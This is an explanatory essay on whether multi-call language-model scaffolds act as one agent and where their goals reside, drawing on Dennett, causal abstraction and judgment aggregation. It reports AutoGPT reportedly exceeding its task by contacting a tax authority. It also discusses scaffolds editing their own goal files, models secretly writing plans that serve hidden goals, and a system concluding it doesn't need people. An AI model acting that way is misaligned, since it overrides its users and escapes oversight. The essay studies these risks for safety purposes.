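# When multi-call language-model scaffolds constitute a single agent

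## What is a multi-call scaffold, and what would make it an agent?

A multi-call scaffold is a software system that sends many separate queries to a language model and combines the answers with ordinary program code. Users usually see only their request and the result, so it is natural for them to think of the system as one thing with one aim, and sometimes that may be right. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) identifies as a safety problem the possibility that several simpler AI systems might accidentally form a collective agent with goals that none of them has alone. Knowing what the parts of a scaffold are, and how little each retains, helps show when that could happen.

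### Calls, instances and the code between them

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what text the model produces for a given input, and these do not change in ordinary use. A call is one query to the model, which takes in text and generates a continuation one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. The context window is the largest number of tokens that one call can handle. According to OpenAI's documentation page *Conversation state*, the input, the output and any intermediate reasoning all count towards that limit.

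Because the weights stay fixed, the model retains nothing from a call once it ends. OpenAI describes each request as "independent and stateless". Under Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, programmers likewise send the full conversation history with every new request. A chatbot that seems to remember an earlier message has received the whole exchange again as input. Both companies can now store the history on their own servers, but this storage is separate from the model. Anthropic's stored threads, still a trial feature, expire five minutes after the last request, and OpenAI bills customers for all the earlier text again at each step of a stored chain.

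According to Anthropic's documentation, the earlier replies in a conversation need not come from the model, which matters for the question of agency. The surrounding code supplies the conversation's history, so a programmer can insert answers the model never gave, and the next call will continue from them.

An instance is a running series of calls with its own context. Each call receives the accumulated text of the earlier ones, usually along with results from tools such as web search. A hundred instances can run on the same weights at once without access to one another's work, because each has a separate context. Engineers commonly call an instance "an agent", meaning a model that uses tools in a loop. "Instance" is the safer word because it leaves open whether anything there has a goal.

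The scaffold is everything that connects the calls: the prompts, the stored text (plans, notes, search results) and the control code. The control code is an ordinary program that determines which call comes next, what input that call receives and when the system stops. The 2023 essay *Scaffolded LLMs* gives AutoGPT and BabyAGI, which chained calls around a stored list of tasks, as the obvious early examples.

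Such systems have since become ordinary commercial software. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, gathered data from practitioners on 86 systems in live or pilot use and found that 59% coordinate more than one model. This doesn't tell us how many systems run several instances, since ten instances can share one model, and a telephone assistant may pair a language model with a speech model and still run only one instance. They also found that 68% of the systems take at most ten steps before a human intervenes, which may be the more informative figure. The typical scaffold of 2025 therefore ran for only a few steps under close human supervision. These percentages are rough, because the respondents came largely from the researchers' own events and networks and the data collection ended in November 2025. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (Fan, Liu and colleagues,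 2026) lists scientific research, software engineering, healthcare and financial analysis among the fields that use larger groups of instances.

### A report-writing system

Suppose a town council uses a scaffold to write a report on whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones. The scaffold has five model instances, each of which makes many calls. One plans the report and splits the question into parts. Three others each research one part: purchase and running costs, battery range in winter, or the experience of other towns. The planner writes a draft from their findings, and the fifth instance criticises it. The control code starts the searchers, carries text between instances, and sends the report to the council once the critic has either approved it or rejected it three times.

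The planner and the searchers make up an orchestrator-worker design. The orchestrator is the instance that divides the task and gives each worker a brief, the written instructions for its part. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a commercial product of this kind. Its orchestrator writes a plan and saves it outside its own context, because the system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. It then starts several workers in parallel, waits for their findings, and either starts more or writes up the result. Each worker has its own context window and works from its brief, so a poor brief wastes effort. When the orchestrator gave its workers only the instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

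In a planner-critic loop, one call proposes, another judges, and the proposal goes back for revision or replacement until it passes. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026), which draws on work with dozens of development teams, calls this "evaluator-optimizer" and counts it among the three patterns that cover the vast majority of systems in production (the other two run calls in a fixed sequence or in parallel). The article also advises setting a maximum number of rounds. Without one, the planner can keep fixing small faults the critic finds long after the proposal has stopped getting better.

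A swarm has no fixed chain of command. The bus example would become one if we removed the planner and the critic, started a hundred searchers with the council's request, and gave them a shared folder. Each instance would read what the others had left there, do some work and add the result. Any division of labour would have to emerge from these exchanges. A small precursor is the simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023, in which separate instances of GPT-3.5 controlled the residents. *Scaffolded LLMs* notes that one can view the entire simulation as a single scaffolded system, but this requires only a program that runs all the instances, so it gives no reason to think that the town wanted anything.

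Good results don't prove agency either. Anthropic found that its lead instance with a team of workers beat a single instance of the lead's model by 90.2% on an internal research test, but it explains the gain by token use. Multi-instance systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and the number of tokens alone accounted for 80% of the variance in performance on a public test of finding obscure information. Fan and colleagues propose to separate the effect of working together from the effect of using more tokens with a ratio, Γ = Φ_M / Φ_S, where Φ_M is the performance of the group and Φ_S is the best that a single instance achieves with the same total budget. Only a value above 1 indicates a gain from working together. Even a high Γ wouldn't establish agency, because it would show only that the parts help one another, as the stations on an assembly line do.

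### The intentional stance

For scaffolds, the best working account of what separates an agent from a productive arrangement comes from philosophy. Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one works out its behaviour from its material and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will do what it was built to do, which is how anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants in the light of those beliefs. People predict chess computers this way. Hardly anyone can trace the program's calculations, but a player who assumes that the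 machine wants to win can often narrow dozens of legal moves to a handful.

On this view, a system is an agent when the intentional stance yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour. Dennett's *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) adds that this holds "whatever its innards", so an agent need not have a single brain or consist of a single model call.

Now suppose the database on winter range is offline when the bus system runs. If we assume the system wants a well-founded report and has registered that a third of the evidence is missing, we will predict that it searches elsewhere or warns the council. If it does, and it also finds ways around later obstacles, we are justified in describing it as having that goal. If it delivers a report with an empty "Winter range" section, we would have predicted its behavior better by reading the control code.

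Not every pipeline is an agent, even if one can describe it as having beliefs and wants. Dennett raised this problem himself, using the lectern in his lecture room as an example. One could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, which correctly predicts that it will stay put. But everybody already knew it would, so the beliefs and wants add nothing. Much the same is true of a scaffold in which one call writes an advertisement and the next translates it into French. One can say that the system wants French advertisements, but anyone who has read its few lines of control code expects the same output without supposing any wants. The trade's loose use of "agent" makes it easy to call every pipeline one. A definition of scaffolds on LessWrong, a forum with a long interest in AI safety, includes the caveat that they don't obviously have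 goals of their own.

A group of calls could be an agent even though each call is stateless, and denying this is the opposite error. Each call receives a page of text, returns another and ends, so no single call lasts long enough to pursue a lasting goal. Dennett answered a similar argument about people by imagining Martian physicists who could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he places an order, without ever thinking of him as wanting something. They would miss that he could have placed the same order by countless other movements and the market would have responded in the same way. In a scaffold, the plan stays in storage from one call to the next, and if one search fails, a quite different one may supply what is needed. Where many routes lead to the same end, a list of the calls leaves out that regularity.

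Scaffolds are an unusual case for this test because only part of the mechanism is easy to read. The control code is often short, and we can predict exactly what it will do by taking the design stance. But nobody can tell from the model's weights what the planner will write when a search fails. I therefore expect the intentional stance to improve our predictions more when the control code leaves more choices to the model, such as which tools to use, in what order, and when to stop.

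Dennett allowed that rival interpretations of the same person may be about equally good. The same is true of systems, since "it wants a sound report" and "it wants a report that the critic will pass" usually predict the same behaviour. He also had the observer start from the wants that a thing *ought* to have, given its purpose. For a machine, that is the purpose its designers had in mind, so the observer shouldn't stop there if the worry is that the machine pursues a different goal. The observer has to infer the goal from what the system does when conditions change, and the formal tests of agency try to make that inference precise.

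### Three questions about one system

Three questions about the bus-report system are easy to confuse. Is the whole system one agent? If so, is its goal in the planner's prompt, the critic's prompt, the control code, or no single component? And if every call in the system is aligned, is the system aligned too? A call is aligned if its output, given only the text it received, keeps to the behaviour its developer specified. The composition of alignment is the claim that a system made only of aligned calls must itself be aligned.

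Some invented variations on the example show that answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. In one version, there is no critic and there are no second attempts. The control code runs the planner, then the searchers, then prints the draft. This scaffold is no more an agent than the advertisement translator. But suppose the briefs leave out the year, so one searcher returns bus prices from 2019 and another returns battery ranges from 2026. Each searcher has done what its brief asked, but the council still gets a misleading comparison. The outcome is bad even though the calls are aligned and don't form a larger agent.

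We can now restore the critic and instruct it to reject any draft in which a claim lacks a published source. The drivers in a neighbouring town have useful experience of winter breakdowns, but nobody has published it, so it is cut in the first revision. Bus manufacturers publish a great deal, so their figures stay. By the third round the report relies heavily on sales material. Treating the system as a single agent trying to get a draft past the critic would have been a good way to predict this. But no component contains that goal. The instructions are to produce a balanced report in the planner's prompt, to find facts in the briefs and to require sources in the critic's prompt, and every call follows its instructions.

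In the final variation, only the critic's prompt changes. It now also contains the council's question and an instruction to reject one-sided evidence. The system works around obstacles as persistently as before, so it is just as much one agent, and an observer who measured only how persistently each system pursues an acceptable draft could not tell the two apart. But its goal is now written in plain text that anyone can inspect, and the report is much more likely to be what the council wanted.

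## How can one test whether a scaffold behaves as one agent?

Dennett's criterion leaves much to the judgement of whoever applies it. Two engineers watching the bus-report system work around a missing database may disagree about whether it is pursuing a goal or only running a well-written error handler. Jørgensen and colleagues keep Dennett's idea that agency depends on successful prediction, but they compare two models of the same system, one with many choosers and one with fewer. If the model with fewer choosers still predicts correctly after someone interferes with the system, the group counts as a collective agent.

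### Two models and a mapping

The detailed model has two layers. One contains the events of a run, such as a searcher's findings, a draft and the critic's verdict. The other contains the mechanisms that produce those events. For a component that makes choices, the mechanism is its policy, the complete rule that leads from what it sees to what it does. Policies can depend on one another. For example, making the critic stricter about sources may change how the planner writes. A solution to the model is therefore a set of policies, each a rational response to the others. The best-known kind is a Nash equilibrium, in which no component could do better by changing only its own policy.

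Whether a component of this model is an agent depends on the utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and the notion of rationality that the tester supplies. Jørgensen and colleagues mostly use best response, under which a policy is rational if it maximises expected utility given everything else in the system. A component is an agent if its policy is rational in this sense under every setting of the other mechanisms, including settings that never occur in practice.

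The simple model merges several components into one. For the bus-report system, it might combine the planner and the three searchers into a single chooser whose goal is to get a draft past the critic. A mapping with two parts connects the detailed model to the simple one. The first part, τ, turns detailed events into coarse ones. It might reduce all the notes and drafts to a single number, the share of the report that relies on manufacturers' figures. The second part, ω, translates interventions, so taking the winter-range database offline in the detailed model might become "less independent evidence is available" in the simple one.

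We now have two ways to predict what happens when the database goes down. We can intervene in the detailed model, let the policies settle, and simplify the result. Or we can simplify the intervention first and work out what the single chooser would do. The simple model is a valid abstraction if both routes give the same answer:

P_{S(M; y)}(τ(V)) = P_{S(M\*; ω(y))}(V\*)

M is the detailed model and V its events, while M\* and V\* are their simple counterparts. y is an intervention on the detailed mechanisms, S is the set of solutions that remain after it, and P gives the probabilities of events under those solutions. The left side means "intervene, then simplify" and the right side means "simplify, then intervene". The equation has to hold for every intervention that ω translates. It also has to hold when nobody intervenes, so the simple model must get ordinary runs right.

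This demand is looser than it looks, because the mapping may leave some interventions untranslated and the framework sets almost no limits on how it translates the others. Someone who wanted to find a single agent could test only a few convenient interventions, or could assign the system a new goal after each one so that the prediction was always correct. Jørgensen and colleagues think that any further restrictions must come from the particular application. For a scaffold, it would be sensible to fix the mapping using one set of interventions and then test it on another.

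### Why an agent has to respond

If a utility function assigns every outcome the same value, every policy maximises it. Every component then qualifies as a best-responding agent, including the line of code that counts the critic's rejections. This description is never wrong, because it predicts nothing useful. Dennett's lectern example illustrates the same problem informally.

Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as an agent whose policy differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. It isn't enough for the action to differ. The rejection counter acts differently after the third rejection than after the second, but it follows the same rule throughout, and it would still count to three if we gave the critic impossible standards. A planner would change its policy if it responded to the impossible standards by warning the council, when it would otherwise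 have kept revising.

The definition excludes components that never respond, but it still allows some empty descriptions. A component that changes its policy for no reason qualifies under a constant utility function, which ranks all changes equally. So the tester also needs a utility function that rules out some responses, and has to check whether the system avoids them.

### When rigid parts cannot make an agent

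Much of a scaffold is rigid code, so it would be useful to know when rigid parts can't add up to an agent. The paper's Proposition 16 covers one such case. It assumes that the simple model is a *strong* abstraction, meaning that every intervention one could make in it corresponds to some intervention in the detailed model. It then sets two conditions:

- (i) The simplification keeps every distinction among the inputs to the merged chooser.
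- (ii) Each component inside the merged chooser has an independent mechanism, which is a policy that stays the same whatever the other mechanisms do.

If both hold, the merged chooser is not a non-trivial agent. Parts whose policies never respond can't produce a whole whose policy does.

The proof compares any two settings of the merged chooser's surroundings in the simple model. Because the abstraction is strong, each setting results from some intervention in the detailed model. The components keep the same policies under both interventions, so they respond to the same inputs in the same way. This remains true after simplifying because the simplification merges no inputs, and the consistency equation implies that it also holds in the simple model. The merged chooser therefore has the same policy in both settings.

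Condition (i) matters more than one might expect. Suppose a filter always keeps figures from government sites and always drops figures from blogs, and a simple model of the system records only whether the search found a source. If the search engine starts to return more blogs, the simple model will make the system look choosier about its sources, even though the filter hasn't changed. The apparent response comes from treating two kinds of input as one.

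This matters for language models because their weights don't change during a run. If we count everything in the context window as a call's input, each call applies the same fixed rule from text to text, and condition (ii) holds for any scaffold made of calls and fixed code. To conclude that no scaffold can be a non-trivial agent, we would also need condition (i), and a model that kept every distinction in the calls' text would hardly be simple. Any useful single-agent description omits most of the text. Under such a description, a scaffold that reads an outage notice and changes its plan can appear as a chooser changing its policy, which the proposition allows.

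The proposition is therefore most useful for short pipelines with few possible inputs, and it offers little assurance about scaffolds whose calls read long documents. Jørgensen and colleagues present it as a first example of the kind of theorem they want. They suggest it could help with debate, a safety method in which models argue against each other, by showing that the supposed opponents are not jointly pursuing some other goal.

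### The same voters under three rules

In the paper's numerical experiment, which modeled pollution rather than software, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens, and each country voted on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility was aq − bq² − dQ², where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country, Q is the world total, and a, b and d vary from person to person. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point and are harmed by the world total. The researchers intervened by lowering a for individual citizens, as a tax or a publicity campaign might.

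The detailed model had 1,000 choosers. The simple model had five, each a country with a utility function of the same form as a citizen's. The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 sample interventions to learn ω, which translates changes in citizens' preferences into changes in countries' preferences. They then tested it on 500 new interventions. Their baseline prediction was that every country would keep polluting as it had before the intervention.

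They tested this under three voting rules. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule (VCG), citizens report their utility functions, the country chooses the level with the highest total utility, and payments give everyone an incentive to report honestly. Under median voting, the middle vote wins. Under the random dictator rule, one randomly chosen citizen decides for the country. Treating each country as a single agent cut the prediction error by 95.0% under VCG and by 88.6% under median voting. Under a random dictator, its error was 9.3% higher than the baseline's.

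The VCG result is the least surprising of these because adding up the citizens' utility functions gives another function of exactly the same form. The single-agent description is therefore correct by construction, and the remaining 5% is the network's error in learning the translation. Median voting is better evidence because the single-agent description wasn't guaranteed to work there. But the test was still an easy one, since the researchers drew everyone's preferences from the same fairly narrow ranges, so no country had two hostile camps. In a country divided almost evenly, a small shift of opinion could move the median from one camp to the other, and I doubt that a smooth utility function would predict this well.

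The error figure for the random dictator combines two causes of failure. A country that hands the decision to a different person each time has no stable preference for the simple model to capture, and the random draw also adds noise that no forecast of a single number could anticipate. Under the other two rules, the interventions moved pollution by about 1.25 in total across the five countries. Under a random dictator, the baseline's error was 4.65, and most of that must come from the noise. The consistency equation requires only matching probabilities, so the random dictator might do better on a test that compared whole distributions.

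For a scaffold, the serious baseline for judging the single-agent description is still a prediction by someone who has read the control code. A prediction that nothing will change is a weak baseline, because it is easy to beat when someone has just changed people's preferences.

Still, the comparison between the rules is instructive, because the citizens were the same people throughout and only the method of combining their votes changed. In a scaffold, that method is part of the control code. Suppose nine calls each propose how many pages the bus report should give to running costs. The code could take the median proposal, or it could pick one of the nine at random. If the simulation is any guide, a programmer could make the group more or less like a single agent by rewriting that one line, without touching the model or the prompts. (If the nine calls always agree, of course, it makes no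 difference which one the code picks.)

It is too early to rely heavily on this. The paper tests no language models, and its appendix only proposes ways to apply the framework to them. Its simulated citizens have fixed preferences and reach an equilibrium, and Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that their models don't naturally describe policies that are still changing as participants adapt to one another. In the bus-report system, the planner gets three rounds with the critic, which may be too few for their policies to settle.

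### Rational as a group

One can require more than predictable behaviour. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have long argued that a group can itself be an agent if it is organised in the right way. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) sets three conditions for any agent, whether a person, a firm or a robot: it has states that represent how things are, it has states that represent how it would like things to be, and it can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals based on those beliefs. To function well, it must also be rational as a whole. A group can fail to meet this requirement even if each member is perfectly consistent, and a scaffold that lets its calls vote can easily fail to meet it.

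Suppose three calls check a bus price before it goes into the report. The control code asks each one whether the source is reliable, whether the price is current, and whether to cite it. All three accept that the report should cite a price if and only if its source is reliable and the price is current.

| | The source is reliable | The figure is current | So cite it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call A | yes | yes | yes |
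| Call B | yes | no | no |
| Call C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every call has reasoned correctly from its own premises, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion, a result known as the discursive dilemma. Mongin (2017), in *Judgment Aggregation*, traces it to a legal paradox described by Kornhauser and Sager, which Pettit generalised and which List and Pettit then turned into an impossibility theorem. List concludes that a group may be able to stay rational only if it stops settling each question by its members' views on that question alone.

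The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* uses the example of a court to explain two obvious repairs. In the premise-based procedure, the members vote on the premises and the group derives its conclusion from the results. In the conclusion-based procedure, they vote on the conclusion and ignore the premises. With the same individual answers, our three calls would cite the price under the premise-based procedure but leave it out under the conclusion-based one. Pettit, in a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *The Discursive Dilemma* (2016), describes a vote on the conclusion as "sacrificing collective rationality for the sake of responsiveness to individuals". A vote on the premises sacrifices responsiveness to individuals to preserve collective rationality.

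For a scaffold, the conclusion-based procedure does little harm if the control code discards the other votes. It can cause problems when different components receive different results. The planner might receive the results that the source is reliable and the figure is current, and build a paragraph around the price, while a citation checker might receive the vote against citing the price and delete it. The system would then be working against itself, and an observer who treated it as one agent with one set of beliefs would not know which outcome to expect.

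The premise-based procedure avoids this, but it can produce a decision that none of the system's calls agrees with. Suppose there is a third requirement, that the figure is relevant to the council's question, and each of the three calls rejects a different requirement. Each requirement then passes by two votes to one, so the system cites the figure. Yet an auditor who asked each call whether the system should cite it would get a no from all three. List notes that human groups, too, may hold an attitude that no member shares.

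Voting on premises also rewards strategic answers. In the original example, call B opposes citing the price and could prevent it by falsely reporting that the source is unreliable, because that premise would then fail. The VCG rule uses payments to remove this incentive, but ordinary control code has no equivalent. Whether language-model calls would answer strategically is an empirical question. If they did, we would predict the system better by modelling each call separately than by treating the system as one agent.

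*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* disputes that the dilemma tells us anything about group minds. It tested the argument empirically and found no gap between the attitudes of groups and those of their members. On its account, people expect less consistency from majority voting than from an individual, which makes the dilemma a problem of institutional design. That seems fair, but the dilemma is still useful here. A consistent voting procedure won't turn a scaffold into an agent, but a designer who wants the system to act on one coherent set of beliefs has to choose a procedure that produces one.

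### Objections to a predictive test

Two people could correctly apply the causal test to the same scaffold and reach different verdicts. They might merge different instances, such as only the planner and the searchers, with the critic treated as part of their surroundings, or all five. They might also look at different features of the report, such as which topics it covers or whose figures it uses. The verdict also depends on the notion of rationality. Jørgensen and colleagues show that two players with identical goals can form one agent under one notion but not under another.

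I don't think this invalidates the test. Dennett's version already allowed for rival interpretations, and the formal version at least requires the tester to write the choices down. But a positive result shows only that the scaffold behaves like one agent with a particular goal, at a particular level of detail, under particular interventions. A scaffold might pass when the tester takes databases offline but fail when someone rewrites a brief.

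A deeper objection is that behaviour is only evidence of agency. List holds that if we can interpret something as an agent, this is good evidence that it meets his three conditions, but agency consists in meeting them. *Explaining collective agency* also rejects treating a group as a black box when interpreting it, and argues that knowledge of the individual members' beliefs and intentions matters.

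This objection matters in practice for scaffolds because testers can read much of what is inside them. Imagine two versions of the bus-report system that respond in the same way to every intervention we have tried. One stores a plan and checks its progress against it. The other relies on a list of fallback searches that a programmer wrote for exactly these failures. The two will probably behave differently at the first failure the programmer didn't foresee. More interventions would eventually reveal the difference, but reading the code and the stored text might reveal it in an afternoon.

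Other philosophers look for intentions that the participants share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* discusses whether intention distinguishes acting together from merely producing a combined result. Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, concentrates on small groups in which nobody has authority over the others, such as two people singing a duet. This excludes an orchestra with a conductor. A scaffold in which an orchestrator briefs workers looks more like the orchestra, so it would fall outside those cases however smoothly it ran. A small group of instances without a leader would at least be a candidate.

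The causal test could easily give the opposite verdict on both, since it does not depend on shared intentions or authority. Jørgensen and colleagues are willing to consider whether a school of fish avoiding a predator is one agent, or even a market whose buyers and sellers want different things. For List, even a shared intention is not enough to make a group an agent. He points out that workers who strike together may well share one, but the agency remains with the individual workers.

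I think prediction is the right place to start for someone who needs to know what a scaffold will do next. If a system reliably steers a report towards the manufacturers' figures, the lack of a joint intention among its calls doesn't make it any safer. Shared intentions become important when we ask how the calls stay coordinated. If the instances coordinate through a plan in a shared folder, deleting or altering that plan should change what the whole group does, and a tester can include this among the interventions.

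## Where do the goals of a scaffolded system reside?

If changing the plan in a shared folder redirects the whole system, the plan contained at least part of the system's goal. A tester can check every other component the same way, from the user's request to the line of code that determines when the system stops. These tests help people correct a system that is pursuing the wrong goal, since rewriting a prompt won't help if the goal lies in the stopping rule.

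### Seven places to look

The council's request is the obvious place to look for the bus-report system's goal. If the goal is there, the system will pursue whatever the council requests, and asking for a report on trams would redirect it without any other change. Most users assume that their software works this way. But a request is short and leaves a good deal open. The council asked whether to replace its buses and didn't mention how much weight to give the drivers' jobs, so something else has to determine that.

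The system's goal may reside partly in the system prompts. A system prompt is fixed text that the developer places ahead of everything else in a call, and each of the five instances has its own. The goal is there only if the developer's text determines what counts as success and the request just supplies the subject. In that case, two councils with quite different wishes would get reports that meet the same standard.

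Training also leaves a model with dispositions, such as a tendency to be helpful or to avoid harm. If the goal is in the weights, it will persist across different prompts but disappear when the model is replaced. *Scaffolded LLMs* repeats Dan Neidle's claim that AutoGPT, asked only to find agents who advertised tax-avoidance schemes, then tried to pass the information to the UK tax authority. The essay attributes this to ambiguous language, but a trained tendency to report wrongdoing would explain it equally well. Running the same request on a different model would help distinguish the two explanations.

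The system's goals may reside in its current plan, because later calls may read little else. Seth Herd (2023), in *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*, observed that AutoGPT takes its top-level goal from the user but creates its own subgoals, and sometimes pursues a subgoal obsessively. In such a case, the plan guides the system's behavior in place of the user's request, and deleting an item from the plan would change what the system does next.

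Unlike a plan, stored memory records the past, and it can persist from one run to the next. Suppose the bus system stores a note that the council praised its last report for being short. Every later report may then be short, regardless of the new request. The transcript of the current run is also memory of this kind, since each call receives it as input.

The control code determines which drafts the council sees, even though it contains no instructions about buses. Suppose the planner writes ten drafts and the code forwards the one with the most citations. The system then steers towards citations, even if no prompt mentions them. The effect is stronger when the drafts differ more. If their citation counts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8, the winning draft will have about 12 more citations than the average one. If the ten drafts are nearly identical, the rule has almost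 no effect.

The last candidate lies outside the running system, with the people or the process that chose it. Imagine that the council's staff tried six scaffolds and kept the one whose reports drew the fewest complaints. They may have got a system that avoids controversy, although nobody asked for one. *Scaffolded LLMs* makes this argument about open-source development, where the scaffolds that spread are the ones programmers copy and modify, whatever the programmers believe they are looking for. If the staff's taste changed, only their next choice of scaffold would be affected. The selection therefore explains how the system came to have its goal, but someone who wants to change that goal today has to look among the other six candidates.

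### A swap test

In the swap test, the tester replaces one component, holds the rest fixed, and checks whether the system now steers towards a different outcome. Switching off the search tool would make the bus report worse, but the planner would still direct the system towards the same kind of report, so a different result alone doesn't show that the goal has changed. The tester must therefore add obstacles after the swap and see which outcome the system returns to. Let G(c₁, …, cₙ) be the outcome to which a system with components c₁ to cₙ returns under a fixed list of obstacles. Component i carries the goal if replacing cᵢ with some cᵢ′ changes G and the new outcome matches the content of cᵢ′. The second condition rules out swaps that merely break something.

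Two hypothetical versions of the bus system are both told to produce a balanced report. In version A, a single critic runs on the same model as the planner and judges each draft against the council's request. The control code sends the draft once the critic approves. Version B has three critics, and each one's own prompt demands balance. They run on models from three different companies, and none uses the planner's model. The control code requires two approvals, and the council's publishing software checks for them again. In both versions, the planner keeps revising until a draft passes.

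*Illustrative only: the systems are invented and the results are predictions.*

| What the tester swaps in | Version A then steers towards | Version B then steers towards |
|---|---|---|
| A request to make the case for electric buses | a one-sided report | a balanced report, because the critics return one-sided drafts |
| A planner's prompt that favours electric buses | a balanced report, because the critic returns one-sided drafts | a balanced report, for the same reason |
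| A prompt for one critic that favours electric buses | a one-sided report, because the planner revises until it passes | a balanced report, because the other two critics outvote this one |
| A rule in the control code that accepts any draft with fifty citations | a heavily cited report | a balanced report, because the publishing software returns drafts without two approvals |
| A planner's model trained to favour electric buses | a one-sided report, because the critic runs on it too | a balanced report, because the critics run on other models |

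Four of the five swaps redirect version A. Each of the four is enough to change the goal while the other parts stay the same, so there is no point in asking which part really holds it.

None of the five single swaps redirects version B. Rewriting two critics' prompts together would produce one-sided reports, so a tester who tried only single swaps might wrongly conclude that no component carries the goal. The tester therefore has to try combinations, and a system with twenty components has 190 pairs to test but only 20 single swaps. Version B is also harder to correct, although a single mistake is unlikely to corrupt it. A council that changed its mind and wanted a one-sided report could not get one by changing its request.

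The result depends on which swaps the tester tries. Changing the control code and the publishing software together would redirect version B, and whether that counts as one swap or two depends on where the tester draws the boundaries between components. If all three critics ran on the planner's model, the result in the last row would be different, because one change to the weights would alter every judge at once.

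### Goals in plain language

Some writers think that scaffolds have made this question much easier. *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) describes systems that store their goals, beliefs and plans in files as ordinary sentences. The surrounding program determines how each sentence is used, for instance by passing the goals and the latest observations to the model whenever the system needs a plan. Anyone can read the files to find out what the system is trying to do. In Park and colleagues' simulated town, one resident started a day with the goal of standing in a local election and spent it asking the neighbours for their votes.

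Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument rests on a comparison with systems that learn a goal from numerical rewards. In one case, researchers rewarded a program for hitting targets along the course of a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly. They point out that one could tell a language-based system in plain English to win the race. Another program, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys after it had far more than it needed. A system that knew the keys were only for opening chests would stop once it had enough.

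They also expect dangerous plans to be easier to catch, since a person or a less capable AI system could read them and intervene. They apply this argument to Joe Carlsmith's estimate of about a 10% chance of catastrophe through loss of control if anyone builds artificial general intelligence. If this kind of architecture reduces two of Carlsmith's factors tenfold and halves another, the estimate falls to about 0.05%. With more modest reductions, it falls to 1.9%. They assumed these reductions, so the figures illustrate what the argument would imply but aren't independent evidence for it.

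In a 2023 post, Herd reached a similar view by a different argument. He compared scaffolds to models of the human mind in which separate parts handle memory, planning and action, with the language model at the centre. Because such a system does much of its thinking in English, he hoped that developers could align it in English too, but he added that this would not solve the whole problem.

The plain-language view works for version A, where someone who reads the request and the critic's prompt will correctly predict what the system pursues. But reading the sentences isn't always enough, because the code can give them an unexpected role. For example, a task list could store the opposite of every task, with a line of code that reverses each entry before the planner sees it. The file would contain "do not research winter range" while the system was researching it. The view can still explain this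 case, since anyone who also reads the code can translate the entries back. The rule that forwards the draft with the most citations is harder to explain, because there is no sentence to translate and every prompt in the system may include a request for balance.

How a scaffolded system acts on a written goal also depends on the model's weights. *Scaffolded LLMs* cites the discovery of "glitch tokens", strings that made some GPT-3 models behave in ways no reader of the text would have expected. Ordinary vagueness is probably a more common problem. For example, "balanced" could mean equal space for both sides or space in proportion to the evidence, and the model's training will favour one reading even if nobody wrote it down.

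Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider the more worrying possibility that a future model has goals of its own and writes plans that secretly serve them. They answer that the model in a scaffold isn't told that its outputs drive an agent, so it has no reason to mislead. And since its weights stay fixed, it could pursue a long-term scheme only by writing the scheme into the system's memory, where people could read it. They add that a second model could grade every plan for danger before the system acts.

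The first part of this answer does not hold for many scaffolds, because developers often tell the model exactly what its outputs do. The goal-drift experiments described below, for example, give the model the role of a portfolio manager and tools for buying and selling shares. The point about memory is better, but it applies only to aims that need a record. If a model slightly prefers manufacturers' figures to drivers' accounts, it will show that preference in every call without any stored record, and over a hundred calls the preference can shape a report as surely as a plan would. A reader commenting on the version that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini posted on the Alignment Forum asked how much of a person's real beliefs and desires text can capture. For a language model, trained dispositions are a large part of what text leaves out.

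Herd has since become more worried. In *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, Herd (2025) imagines a capable and well-meaning system that has learned to ask why it is doing each part of a task. Each part usually serves a larger goal, and the user's request is at the top of the chain. But only some kind of tag distinguishes that request from the subgoals beneath it. If the system asks why it follows the request, it will find only dispositions that training left implicit in the weights. It might conclude that its goal is to follow instructions, which would be harmless, or that being helpful means obeying whatever came earlier in its context window and that it doesn't need people for that. Herd doesn't claim to know which is more likely, and in September 2025 he could find no experiment that had tested the idea directly.

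A further drawback of keeping a goal in a labelled file is that a system with permission to change its own files can edit the goal as easily as its developers can. For this reason, *Scaffolded LLMs* describes a separate goal module as having both benefits and risks. A developer could reduce the risk by making the file read-only, but this would not affect goals in the weights or the code.

### Which text wins over a long run

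The timing of a swap also matters. If the tester rewrites a prompt halfway through a run rather than before it begins, the new prompt has to compete with pages of work towards the old goal. Researchers call an agent's tendency to depart from its original goal over time *goal drift*. Their experiments use single instances in simulations, not large scaffolds, but they do put several of the seven candidates in conflict.

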